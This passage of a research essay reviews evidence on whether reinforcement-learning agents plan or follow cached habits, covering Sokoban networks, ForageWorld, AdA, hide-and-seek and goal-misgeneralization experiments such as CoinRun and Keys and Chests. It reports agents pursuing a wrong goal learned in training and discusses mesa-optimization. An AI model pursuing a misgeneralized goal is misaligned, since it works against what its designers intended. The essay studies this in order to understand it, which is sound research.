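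Guez and colleagues argued that the network had learned to plan, because it needed relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. But a good collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behavior. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when it acted.

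They began with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto the square. The board alone doesn't determine these facts, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do. The probes predicted them far better from the network's activity than from the board alone.

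Together, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several of these routes grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

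To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activity to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or the box, toward the long one. They counted a change as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they made equally large changes in random directions.

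| Layer changed | Agent takes the long way | Same, random change | Box goes the long way | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random changes varied enormously between sets, so the averages in those columns are rough. Even so, the agent evidently acts on the routes that the probes decode.

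An agent that had memorized its routes could perhaps be steered in the same way, so to show that an agent evaluates its routes, we have to watch it revise them. Bush and colleagues give examples from levels where walls appear or disappear during play, something the agent had not encountered in training. This is similar to opening a hole in the wall beside an agent that usually fetches a key. The examples are suggestive, but they are individual cases without success rates.

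### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the network's activity to send a box in a chosen direction, the box went that way about 49% of the time. Changes that would have left a box stuck mostly failed. When the researchers pushed the agent toward a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

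They still doubted that the network was searching, meaning generating rival plans, evaluating each, and picking the best. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time didn't also need more work from A\*, a standard search algorithm. They had low confidence in this conclusion.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gives a more detailed explanation. Each of the network's 96 internal channels works like a map of the board, and the study classified 59 of them as path channels. High activity on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later go right.

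The network then builds a route in roughly the following way:

1. Connections from the input activate squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Connections between channels extend these short segments one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along a route that leads nowhere and erases it, so that another can take its place.
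4. Where two routes would send a box in different directions, the stronger activity suppresses the weaker.

The connections in step 2 encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of the rules of Sokoban. The network learned this although nobody trained it to predict the next state of the board.

To check that the path channels matter, the researchers erased what these channels carried over from one step to the next while leaving the current observation intact. The rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. The researchers found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they trained separately. Strengthening these connections by a factor of 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10-by-10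 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of mesa-optimization, with an internal planning process and its own learned value function. The case for planning is strong, but the case for a value function is less clear because activity in the path channels does not reflect route length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect the box and the target first. None of this suggests that the network values a means to an end for its own sake.

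In Sokoban, the network's weights appear to store a method for finding routes, which the network uses to work out each route when it needs it. Taufeeque's team trained their network on 900,000 levels that all had the same goal, so learning to plan did not require a variety of goals. The same method works across levels, but each level needs a different list of moves. According to the argument for run-time search, this is when planning should help.

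These findings are harder to apply to XLand. The Sokoban network's internal maps match the squares of the board, and its repeated passes give it time to extend a route. The XLand agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional world, with objects that roll and players who move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

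### Exploring and returning in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents in ForageWorld, which is more like XLand because the agent sees only part of the world at a time. The world is a 96-by-96 grid, and the agent sees the 9-by-11 rectangle around it. To survive, it has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep, and try to avoid predators. Cows wander and run out locally, so the agent can't stay in one place. Every episode has a new layout.

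The agents seem to keep sensible reserves of food, water and energy, which might look like the resource acquisition that Omohundro predicted. But the reward at each step is

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)],

where 5 is half of the maximum and the sign is 1 above that level and −1 below it. With all four quantities above half, the agent earns 0.5 per step. According to the formula, it earns 0.3 with one of them below half and 0.1 with two below, although the researchers write that reward is positive only when all four are above half. On either version, the designers reward the agent directly for keeping reserves. ForageWorld therefore can't show that agents learn to keep them as an unrewarded by-product of other goals.

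Trained agents explore even though the reward has no term for exploration. In a new arena, they first make widening loops around their starting point. Later they return by fairly direct routes to places where they have found food. The weights stay frozen during these tests, so the agents must be remembering the places in their network's temporary internal state. When the researchers replaced the network with one that has no such memory, performance dropped considerably.

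Simmons-Edler and colleagues modeled which food patch an agent would go to, using what had happened at each patch up to 50 steps before the agent next ate. Agents preferred patches where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. An agent that avoids a patch it has nearly emptied resembles a rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food. However, patches ran out throughout training, so the agent could have stored a rule against returning to places where it had eaten a lot.

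The researchers also tested whether the network represents where the agent is going. Using the network's internal state at one moment, a linear model predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps later, better than a baseline based on average movement. The researchers take this as evidence of long-range planning.

Two things weaken that conclusion. The researchers had also trained the network to predict its own current position, and without that objective the decoding was no better than chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. More importantly, a habit can make the future as predictable as a plan does. Anyone who knows a commuter is on the 8:15 train can say where she will be in half an hour, even if she hasn't thought about her route for years. The main experiments include no test like the Sokoban interventions, which here would mean altering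 the represented future position to see whether the agent went somewhere else.

### Does a capable agent need a model of its world?

There is also a mathematical argument that sufficiently general agents must have learned how their world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a goal-conditioned agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

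The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. In a simplified example, suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts. The agent's goal is to try the door ten times and have it open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these. A good agent picks "more than six" when k = 6, which has about a 65% chance of success, and "at most seven" when k = 7, which has about a 62% chance. An observer who knows only the goals and the agent's choices can tell from this switch that the door opens roughly 70% of the time.

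The theorem assumes that the agent reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its maximum failure rate. This must hold for goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the sticky door, with P = 0.7, this gives the following limits:

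| Longest sequence, n | Maximum error with δ = 0.1 | Maximum error with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that can handle very long sequences must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it fails often. Richens and colleagues also prove that this does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can choose perfectly even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

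The theorem applies only if the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other. These assumptions exclude most of the agents discussed here. XLand and ForageWorld agents see only part of their surroundings. A Sokoban player can get a box permanently stuck, so the theorem doesn't cover the clearest known case of learned planning. But its assumptions may not all be necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some of their goals.

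Even where the theorem applies, it does not establish that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it. In principle, a table could list a perfect planner's action for every possible goal and history. An agent that only looked up entries in this table would make the same choices as the planner without ever predicting a consequence. Because the theorem depends only on what an agent would do, the same procedure would extract the same model from both agents.

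No real network could hold such a table for a complicated world, so it would have to compress the table. It could do that with a planning procedure, but also with a set of good rules of thumb.

### Stored habits with flexible steps

An agent can also cache one part of a behavior and work out another. For example, early in a level, the Sokoban network sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this habit pacing, and argued in 2024 that it gives the network time to improve its plan before it does something irreversible.

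There is good evidence that pacing gives the network extra time to plan. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts to pace, and they improve faster than usual while it paces. When the researchers retrained the network with a waiting action that had a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced much of its pacing with waiting. Pacing can also raise the network's score. Four steps lose 0.4 points and solving the level earns a bonus of 10, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level by more than four percentage points.

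The researchers also ran a test similar to the rat experiment on this habit. They gave the network six extra steps to think before it could move, which made most early pacing unnecessary, and about three quarters of it disappeared. So the pacing depends on whether the network still needs time to think, but the network probably doesn't work out in each level that more time would help. A stored rule such as "don't push anything while the plan is still changing" would be enough, and it would be useful in nearly every level. The network does use the extra time differently in each level, because it is planning a route through that level.

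ForageWorld agents may combine cached and newly worked-out behavior in another way. Their first loops look similar from one arena to the next, as a stored routine would, but the places they return to depend on what they found there.

The XLand agent's experimenting could have the same structure. The agent might have cached the decision to start moving things when a task is unclear, and use the goal to determine which objects to move and when to stop. The three-cube puzzle can't confirm this, because the room contained little else to move. The improvised ramp episode suggests otherwise, since the agent threw slabs, which no goal ever mentions.

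Researchers could test whether the behavior is cached by changing the goal mid-episode. They would let the agent start shuffling cubes in a room that also contains spheres and pyramids, then give it an equally puzzling goal about the spheres. If the agent kept shuffling the cubes, it would be following a fixed routine. If it experimented with the spheres instead, its individual steps would depend on the goal, though the habit of experimenting could still be cached.

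## Does breadth of training produce the general behaviors?

Testing whether a broad task distribution makes agents experiment or fetch keys requires comparing agents that differ only in how varied their training was. In the XLand study, Stooke and colleagues did not make this comparison. They never trained a matched agent on just a few tasks, and removing dynamic task generation changed the difficulty and order of the training tasks as well as their variety.

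It is hard to compare agents trained on many tasks fairly with agents trained on few, because the larger training set differs in more than variety. If two agents train for the same number of steps, the one with more tasks practices each of them less. The added tasks may be easier or harder than the original ones, and an automatic curriculum may select from them differently. They may also change how often the same situations recur. Experimenters also have to count instances of the behavior itself, since an agent can score higher just by steering better.

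### More levels of the same game

One way to increase breadth is to give agents more levels of a single game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) did this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* with Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. For each game, they trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, then tested it on new levels.

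Agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, enlarging it also improved scores on the training levels. This is surprising because an agent with 100,000 levels averages only 2,000 steps on each, compared with two million for an agent with 100 levels. What these agents learned in one level must have helped them in others.

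In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had agents play the levels in a fixed order and restart from the first level after any failure. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers randomized the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

More levels therefore discourage an agent from memorizing routes. But each agent played only one game, with one goal. The researchers also measured scores rather than behaviors, so we can't tell from the results whether agents trained on more levels relied more on any particular behavior.

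Training on many levels also doesn't ensure that an agent learns what its reward is for. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

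A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent of this kind that trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Procgen agents needed to close the performance gap between familiar and new levels. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always in the same place.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the error much rarer, and larger shares helped more. The researchers wrote that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Moving the coin changed the feature that had misled the agents, which the earlier increases in the number of levels had not done.

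Even varying the right feature may not be enough if the range is small. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right part of the maze. They enlarged this region step by step, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Keys that no longer open anything

Running to the right in CoinRun is partly a means of reaching the coin and partly an accidental cue. Langosco and colleagues also studied a clearer example of a means, collecting keys to open chests, in a maze game called Keys and Chests. This is the experiment with keys and boxes that Ngo and colleagues describe. There were twice as many chests as keys in training but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so half the test keys were useless.

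The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. The extra keys earned them nothing, and the delay reduced their discounted reward. In a corner of the screen, the game displays pictures of the keys an agent already holds. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

This looks much more like caching than planning. An agent that predicted how an extra key would affect its reward would have ignored the key, and certainly the pictures. A stored rule such as "go to anything that looks like a key" would produce both mistakes, and it would have worked well in training.

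It is less clear that the agents valued keys for their own sake. They gave up some reward to get useless keys, as an agent that valued keys intrinsically would, but an agent following a fixed routine would give up the same reward. The researchers didn't test whether the agents would find unfamiliar ways to reach a key.

Another result from CoinRun is a reason for caution about inferring what an agent values from what it does. These agents had an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, a value function that guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall that ends each level, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, away from the place with the critic's highest estimate. The agent kept going because its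 actor had learned to move right, not because it was pursuing the highest value its critic had learned.

Keys and Chests shows that an agent can develop a lasting attraction to a means without training on many different goals. The mazes varied, but the goal was always to open chests, and each available key was useful. This fits the prediction that caching depends mainly on recurrence, but it isn't a full test, because Langosco and colleagues don't report training other agents with different proportions of keys and chests. They also designed the game to bring out this error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which collects further examples of agents and other systems pursuing the wrong goal, acknowledges that deliberately designed cases reveal little about how often the problem arises in practice.

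### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalizes how an agent can keep a bad habit despite some exceptions in its training. The agent in this analysis pursues the wrong goal in every level. It loses no reward in most training levels, because the wrong goal and the right one require the same actions. The two goals require different actions in a share α of the levels.

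If scores lie between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1 in each of these exceptional levels. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

α × 1 = α.

Suppose training stops improving agents once their average score is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. For example, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, such an agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training. In a new setting where every level is an exception and costs it 0.5, it loses 0.5 on average.

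This condition does not depend on the total number of levels, so if 1% of levels are exceptions, a million levels leave as much room for the wrong goal as a thousand. The theorem shows only that such an agent could pass, not that training will produce one, so it doesn't conflict with the CoinRun result, where 2% of levels made a large difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to make the exceptions more frequent by choosing levels with high regret, which is how far an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible score in a level. An agent that wastes time on useless keys has high regret in mazes full of them, so this curriculum would keep including those mazes, even if nobody had specified that keys were the problem.

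In small gridworlds, agents trained with regret-based curricula learned wrong goals less often than agents trained on randomly sampled levels, though some still did. These curricula can work by changing how often each kind of level comes up, without expanding the range of possible levels.

### Learning from one attempt to the next

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) trained on a far broader task distribution than the Procgen agents, and it shows experimentation more clearly than the original XLand agent. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple pyramid when the two come near each other. The agent often can't see some or all of the rules, so it has to discover them by trying things.

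To make such discoveries useful, the researchers let AdA attempt each training task one to six times in a row. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. After a trial, the objects return to their starting positions, but AdA keeps its memory. Unlike the original XLand agent, AdA also observes its reward. During tests its weights stay frozen, so any improvement from one trial to the next must come from what it remembers.

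AdA improved on more than 80% of the test tasks when it had more trials. The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports scores on a scale where 1 means that AdA did as well as a copy trained further on the test tasks.

| Measure on the test tasks | First trial | After 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score at the 20th percentile | 0.04 | 0.61 |

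In a hand-written task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, while another destroys objects that AdA needs. With only one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. With more trials, it then collects the right objects and combines them more efficiently, and by the eighth trial it scores nearly as well as the copy of AdA that had additional training. The researchers say they saw this pattern consistently in many of their hand-written tasks, but they don't give a count.

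AdA's behavior is better evidence of useful experimentation than the XLand agent's episode with three cubes, because AdA clearly uses what it found in earlier trials. The XLand agent might have shuffled its cubes at random until it succeeded.

### Did varied tasks teach AdA to experiment?

AdA trained on a wide variety of tasks, but many of them also made experimenting useful. In every task with a hidden rule and several trials, AdA could earn more reward by discovering the rule early and remembering it. The repeated trials may therefore explain its behavior as well as the variety does.

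The researchers trained a comparison agent the same way but with only one trial per episode. It did as well as AdA on a single trial. They report no scores for it over several trials, which would have shown whether varied tasks alone can teach an agent to learn from its earlier attempts.

Another experiment provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers kept the same pool of training tasks but raised the maximum number of trials in training from 6 to 24, which gave agents more opportunity to benefit from earlier discoveries. In the test, agents trained with up to 6 trials stopped improving after about 13 trials, while those trained with up to 24 continued to improve, especially if they also had a longer memory. The researchers conclude that longer training episodes teach better ways of exploring and refining a solution, although they inferred this from scores.

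Varied training tasks also weren't enough without a suitable network. When the researchers replaced AdA's main memory component with a standard recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the past, the agent failed to adapt over repeated trials. Letting the recurrent network look back at specific past moments restored most of the performance. All the agents trained on tasks from the same pool.

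### Comparing two pools of tasks

The Adaptive Agents Team also compared agents trained on pools of different sizes. Within each comparison, the agents had the same network size, teacher and type of curriculum, and each trained for 25 billion steps.

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games (a goal and a set of rules) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Possible tasks | 200 million | 25 billion |

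Agents trained on the larger pool of tasks scored higher on new tasks, especially at the 20th percentile. The difference was greater for a network with 75 million parameters in its memory component than for one with 23 million, which suggests that larger networks are more prone to overfitting a smaller pool. The researchers show the scores only in plots. They ran each version once, but found elsewhere that separate runs of a similar agent gave much the same scores.

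The figures for the possible tasks are misleading as a measure of what the agents experienced. Each task that entered training ran for at least 30 trials of at least 75 steps. In 25 billion steps, an agent could therefore train on at most

25,000,000,000 / (30 × 75) ≈ 11 million tasks,

which is less than 6% of even the smaller pool. So both agents probably trained on a similar number of tasks. The main difference was that the agent with the smaller pool met each game and each world about ten times as often.

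This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of breadth. The larger pool had more variety in games and worlds, while the number of tasks the agents trained on was limited in the same way. If the same generator produced both pools, recurrence should also have been similar. But the researchers measured only scores, not how often each agent tried new combinations, moved irrelevant objects or repeated a failed attempt. The higher scores could therefore reflect more general habits, or just better recognition of objects and routes. The experiment also compares broad training with even broader training, since 50,000 games is already a broad training set.

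The researchers ran another comparison that held the number of tasks roughly constant and varied the worlds. Some agents trained in 4,000 worlds, and others trained in one empty room with 5,000 different starting arrangements of objects. In the empty room, larger networks eventually performed worse than smaller ones, whereas in the varied worlds performance kept improving up to a larger network size. But the two groups learned from different teachers and were each tested on their own kind of task, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the worlds. This experiment, too, measured only scores.

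### What AdA did out of habit

Some of AdA's results bear more directly on caching. AdA's input includes the number of trials remaining. An agent that worked out the value of exploring might take more risks in the first trial when seven more were to come, because it could use what it learned in those later trials, while an agent with a stored routine might explore the same way regardless. The researchers compared AdA's first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes and found them almost identical across the test tasks.

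That is weak evidence for a stored routine. AdA might have explored differently without changing its score, and in most of these tasks the best way to earn reward immediately may also be the best way to learn. Training also counted reward from all trials and discounted later reward, which discouraged AdA from giving up reward in an early trial to earn more in later ones.

AdA also had at least one apparent habit that hurt its performance. Two tasks had the same layout, but the goal was to reach a black cube on the left in one and a yellow cube on the right in the other. When AdA had only a few trials, it did worse in the yellow version because it tended to go to the black cube, which was a dead end. The researchers suggest that training had given it a preference for black cubes or for objects on its left. AdA evidently kept this preference through 100 billion steps of varied training, but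 it could override it with new information: after watching a demonstration, it went to the yellow cube.

AdA failed a task called Spacer Tool, which some human players solved. The player must bring two objects close together, but both disappear if the player lifts or touches them. The solution is to push them with a third object. The researchers note that situations like this are extremely rare in XLand. Neither a successful human demonstration nor additional training on the hand-written tasks helped AdA. Using one object to move another is a widely useful skill, but AdA did not learn it from a pool of 25 billion tasks that seldom required it. This is what one would expect if recurrence in training matters, although the task may have been too difficult in other ways.

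### Tool use in a single game

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to use tools without training on a wide range of goals. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained them in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Teams of one to three hiders earned reward when the seekers could see none of them, and the seekers earned reward when they could see any hider. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. All agents could move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

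Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the arena, the reward depends only on who is visible, so the agents earn nothing directly for moving or locking objects. As each team improved, it created a new problem for the other. The researchers identified six phases in this progression.

| Phase | New strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
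| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build a fort | Later still |

Baker and colleagues tracked these phases by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measurements are stronger evidence than a few selected episodes because they show that the behaviors became common as training progressed.

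The experiment shows that competition can make securing objects useful enough for agents to learn it. Locking up the ramps and boxes looks a little like the resource acquisition that Omohundro predicted for advanced AI, but the hiders had one goal, and keeping the ramps from the seekers served it directly. Because these agents never pursued a range of goals, the experiment doesn't show that securing objects is a convergent means for them.

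The researchers also trained separate agents on variants of the game. When hiders could earn extra reward by eating food out of the seekers' sight, they built their fort around the food. When the hiders' only task was to protect food, they pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and trapped them there with boxes. Blocking someone's way with boxes is useful for several goals in this environment, but the hiders in each variant learned to do it by training on that variant alone, so broad training was not necessary.

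### Variety helped, but mainly when it included walls

Baker and colleagues also varied how much the arena changed between episodes and counted the phases that emerged. This experiment comes closer than most to measuring the effect of breadth on behavior.

| Walls and rooms | What else varied between episodes | Phases that emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Team size, number and shape of boxes, starting positions | 6 |
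| Random | Number and shape of boxes, starting positions | 6 |
| Random | Starting positions | 6 |
| None | Team size, number and shape of boxes, starting positions | 4 |
| None | Number and shape of boxes, starting positions | 2 |
| None | Starting positions | 2 |
| None | Nothing | 2 |

With random walls, all six phases emerged even when the teams and boxes stayed the same. Without walls, fewer phases emerged, and in some versions the hiders just carried boxes around as shields. The researchers conclude that variety helps agents discover tool use. One likely reason is that random starting positions sometimes leave a box where a small push blocks a doorway, so an agent first succeeds by accident.

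But removing the walls also made the boxes less useful. A hider can close off a room with one or two boxes, whereas in an open arena it has to build every side of a fort. Varying the team size has a similar problem, because the other versions had a single hider, and larger teams can move and lock more boxes before the seekers arrive. The drop from six phases to two could therefore result from less variety or from the boxes being less useful.

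A simpler arena helps to separate these explanations. It had a single room in one corner with fixed walls, and the doors and starting positions changed each episode. It varied much less than the main game, but the room made boxes very useful for blocking doors. The agents still went through the first four phases, compared with only two in the open arena with one hider and varied boxes. The usefulness of the room seems to have mattered more than the variety of the arena, although the two arenas also differed in the number of objects and in whether agents could lock the ramps.

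### Did the hiders' skills transfer?

If hide-and-seek had taught the agents generally useful habits, they should have had an advantage in other tasks with the same objects. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks. For comparison, they trained two other groups of agents on the same tasks. One group started from scratch, and the other had previously been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

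| New task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Remember how many hidden boxes went each way | Slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring |
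| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slower learning |

Building a shelter closely resembles building a fort, which the hiders had practiced in many millions of episodes, yet the practice gave them no advantage. Agents from the first phase, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later phases. Baker and colleagues think that the agents reused what they had learned about recognizing objects and places, but that their skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to reuse.

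This test may underestimate what the agents had stored. Before the additional training, the researchers reset the last layer of the network, which turns its internal state into actions, and this may have erased some habits. A more direct test of caching would leave the network unchanged and make the ramps useless, for instance by giving the hiders a sealed room with a roof. If the hiders still hurried to lock up the ramps, they would be acting from habit.

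### A decisive experiment

No experiment described so far varies breadth and recurrence separately and then tests whether a means has become a habit. Researchers could run such an experiment with the grid house and its locked doors, using a fast platform such as XLand-MiniGrid.

They would train four groups of goal-conditioned agents:

| | Key helps in 5% of tasks | Key helps in 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
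| 5 goals | Narrow, rarely useful | Narrow, often useful |
| 200 goals | Broad, rarely useful | Broad, often useful |

All groups would have the same type of network, floor plans, number of tasks and amount of computation. Each agent's five goals should be drawn separately at random from the 200, since a single set might happen to be unusually easy. Within each group, the key should help equally often for every goal. If it helped with only some goals, the agents could store a separate answer for each. The researchers should also sample the tasks at random, without an automatic curriculum that might change how often keys are useful, and give no reward for handling keys.

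If all the agents trained with the same amount of computation, those with five goals would practice each goal 40 times as much as those with 200. The researchers should therefore save copies of the agents throughout training and compare them both after equal training and at equal success on familiar tasks. They should also check that all the agents can fetch a key when there is no other way through, because an agent that never learned to use keys can't have a habit of misusing them. Each group would need perhaps ten separately trained agents, since testing one agent for thousands of episodes shows little about what another training run would produce.

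For the test, the researchers would freeze the weights, open an unfamiliar hole in the wall beside the agent, and place the key in the other direction. After checking that the agent uses such holes when there is no key, they would count how often it makes an unnecessary detour for the key, with both familiar and new goals. They could also lengthen the detour from 5 steps to 10 and then 20, so that fetching the useless key takes longer. To estimate how often an agent picks up a key by accident, they would run the same test on agents trained in houses where keys never open anything.

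| Hypothesis | Effect of training on more goals | Effect of making keys useful more often |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth itself causes caching | More detours, whether keys were often or rarely useful | Little change |
| Recurrence causes caching | Little change | More detours, with few goals or many |
| Variety favors planning | Fewer detours, especially where keys were often useful | More detours with 5 goals, but little change with 200 |
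| Variety makes habits more general | Little change for familiar goals, more detours for new goals where keys were often useful | More detours, which carry over to new goals mainly after training on 200 |

Keys and Chests gives some reason to expect many detours from the agents trained with few goals and keys that are often useful. There is much less evidence about the effect of 195 additional goals. If all four groups went straight through the hole, the agents might be planning, or they might share a stored rule for walking through gaps. Testing longer detours would help to distinguish degrees of habit, since an agent that fetches a key 5 steps away but ignores one 20 steps away is taking at least some account of distance.

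The researchers could then continue training and put a hole in the wall in 2% of the tasks, following the CoinRun experiment. If the detours soon disappeared, a small amount of the right variety would have been enough to undo the habit. They could repeat this with holes in 10% of tasks to see whether habits learned with 200 goals take more exceptions to undo than habits learned with five.

The researchers could test for intrinsic value by blocking the useless key with a movable box before the additional training, while leaving the hole open. An agent that worked out how to move the box and took the key would be doing more than following a fixed routine, but it might still be relying on an outdated prediction of reward.

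## Do language-model agents trained on many tasks behave in the same way?

The agents in XLand and hide-and-seek started with random weights, so any habit they showed came from their training or their design. Developers now apply similar training to language models, which have already learned to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing. That writing contains many descriptions of people testing guesses, saving money and trying again after a failure. A language-model agent that experiments in an unfamiliar task may have learned to do so from text, from its later training on tasks, or from both.

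A language model acts by writing text that a program carries out, such as a command to open a file or search the web. The program returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. The user states the goal in the request, so the model is a goal-conditioned agent.

### Where thousands of environments come from

The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on about 85,000 agent tasks.

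| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching | 50,275 | Real web search |
| Fixing faults in software | 24,667 | Real software projects |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real programming notebook |
| Other tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 artificial environments |

Search questions make up 59% of the tasks. The artificial environments make up only about 5%, but they probably account for most of the variety in goals and tools, so the number of tasks is again a poor measure of breadth.

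An AI agent built these environments. For trip planning, it collected data on hotels, restaurants and attractions, stored it in a database, and wrote tools to search it. It then invented a simple task, along with one program that solves it and another that checks answers, and made the task harder step by step. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with a spending limit on meals that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A valid plan is hard to find but easy to check, so a program can assign the reward.

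DeepSeek kept only those tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, the same lower limit that XLand's designers used when choosing worlds. The training algorithm needs some successes because it compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average reward of the group.

When two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get an advantage of 0.75, which makes their steps more likely, and the failed ones get −0.25. When all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

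The solving program may use the database only through the tools, so it cannot solve the task without them. Looking things up before answering is therefore useful in all 4,417 artificial tasks. The designers made this step recur in close to 100% of the tasks, however varied the goals are.

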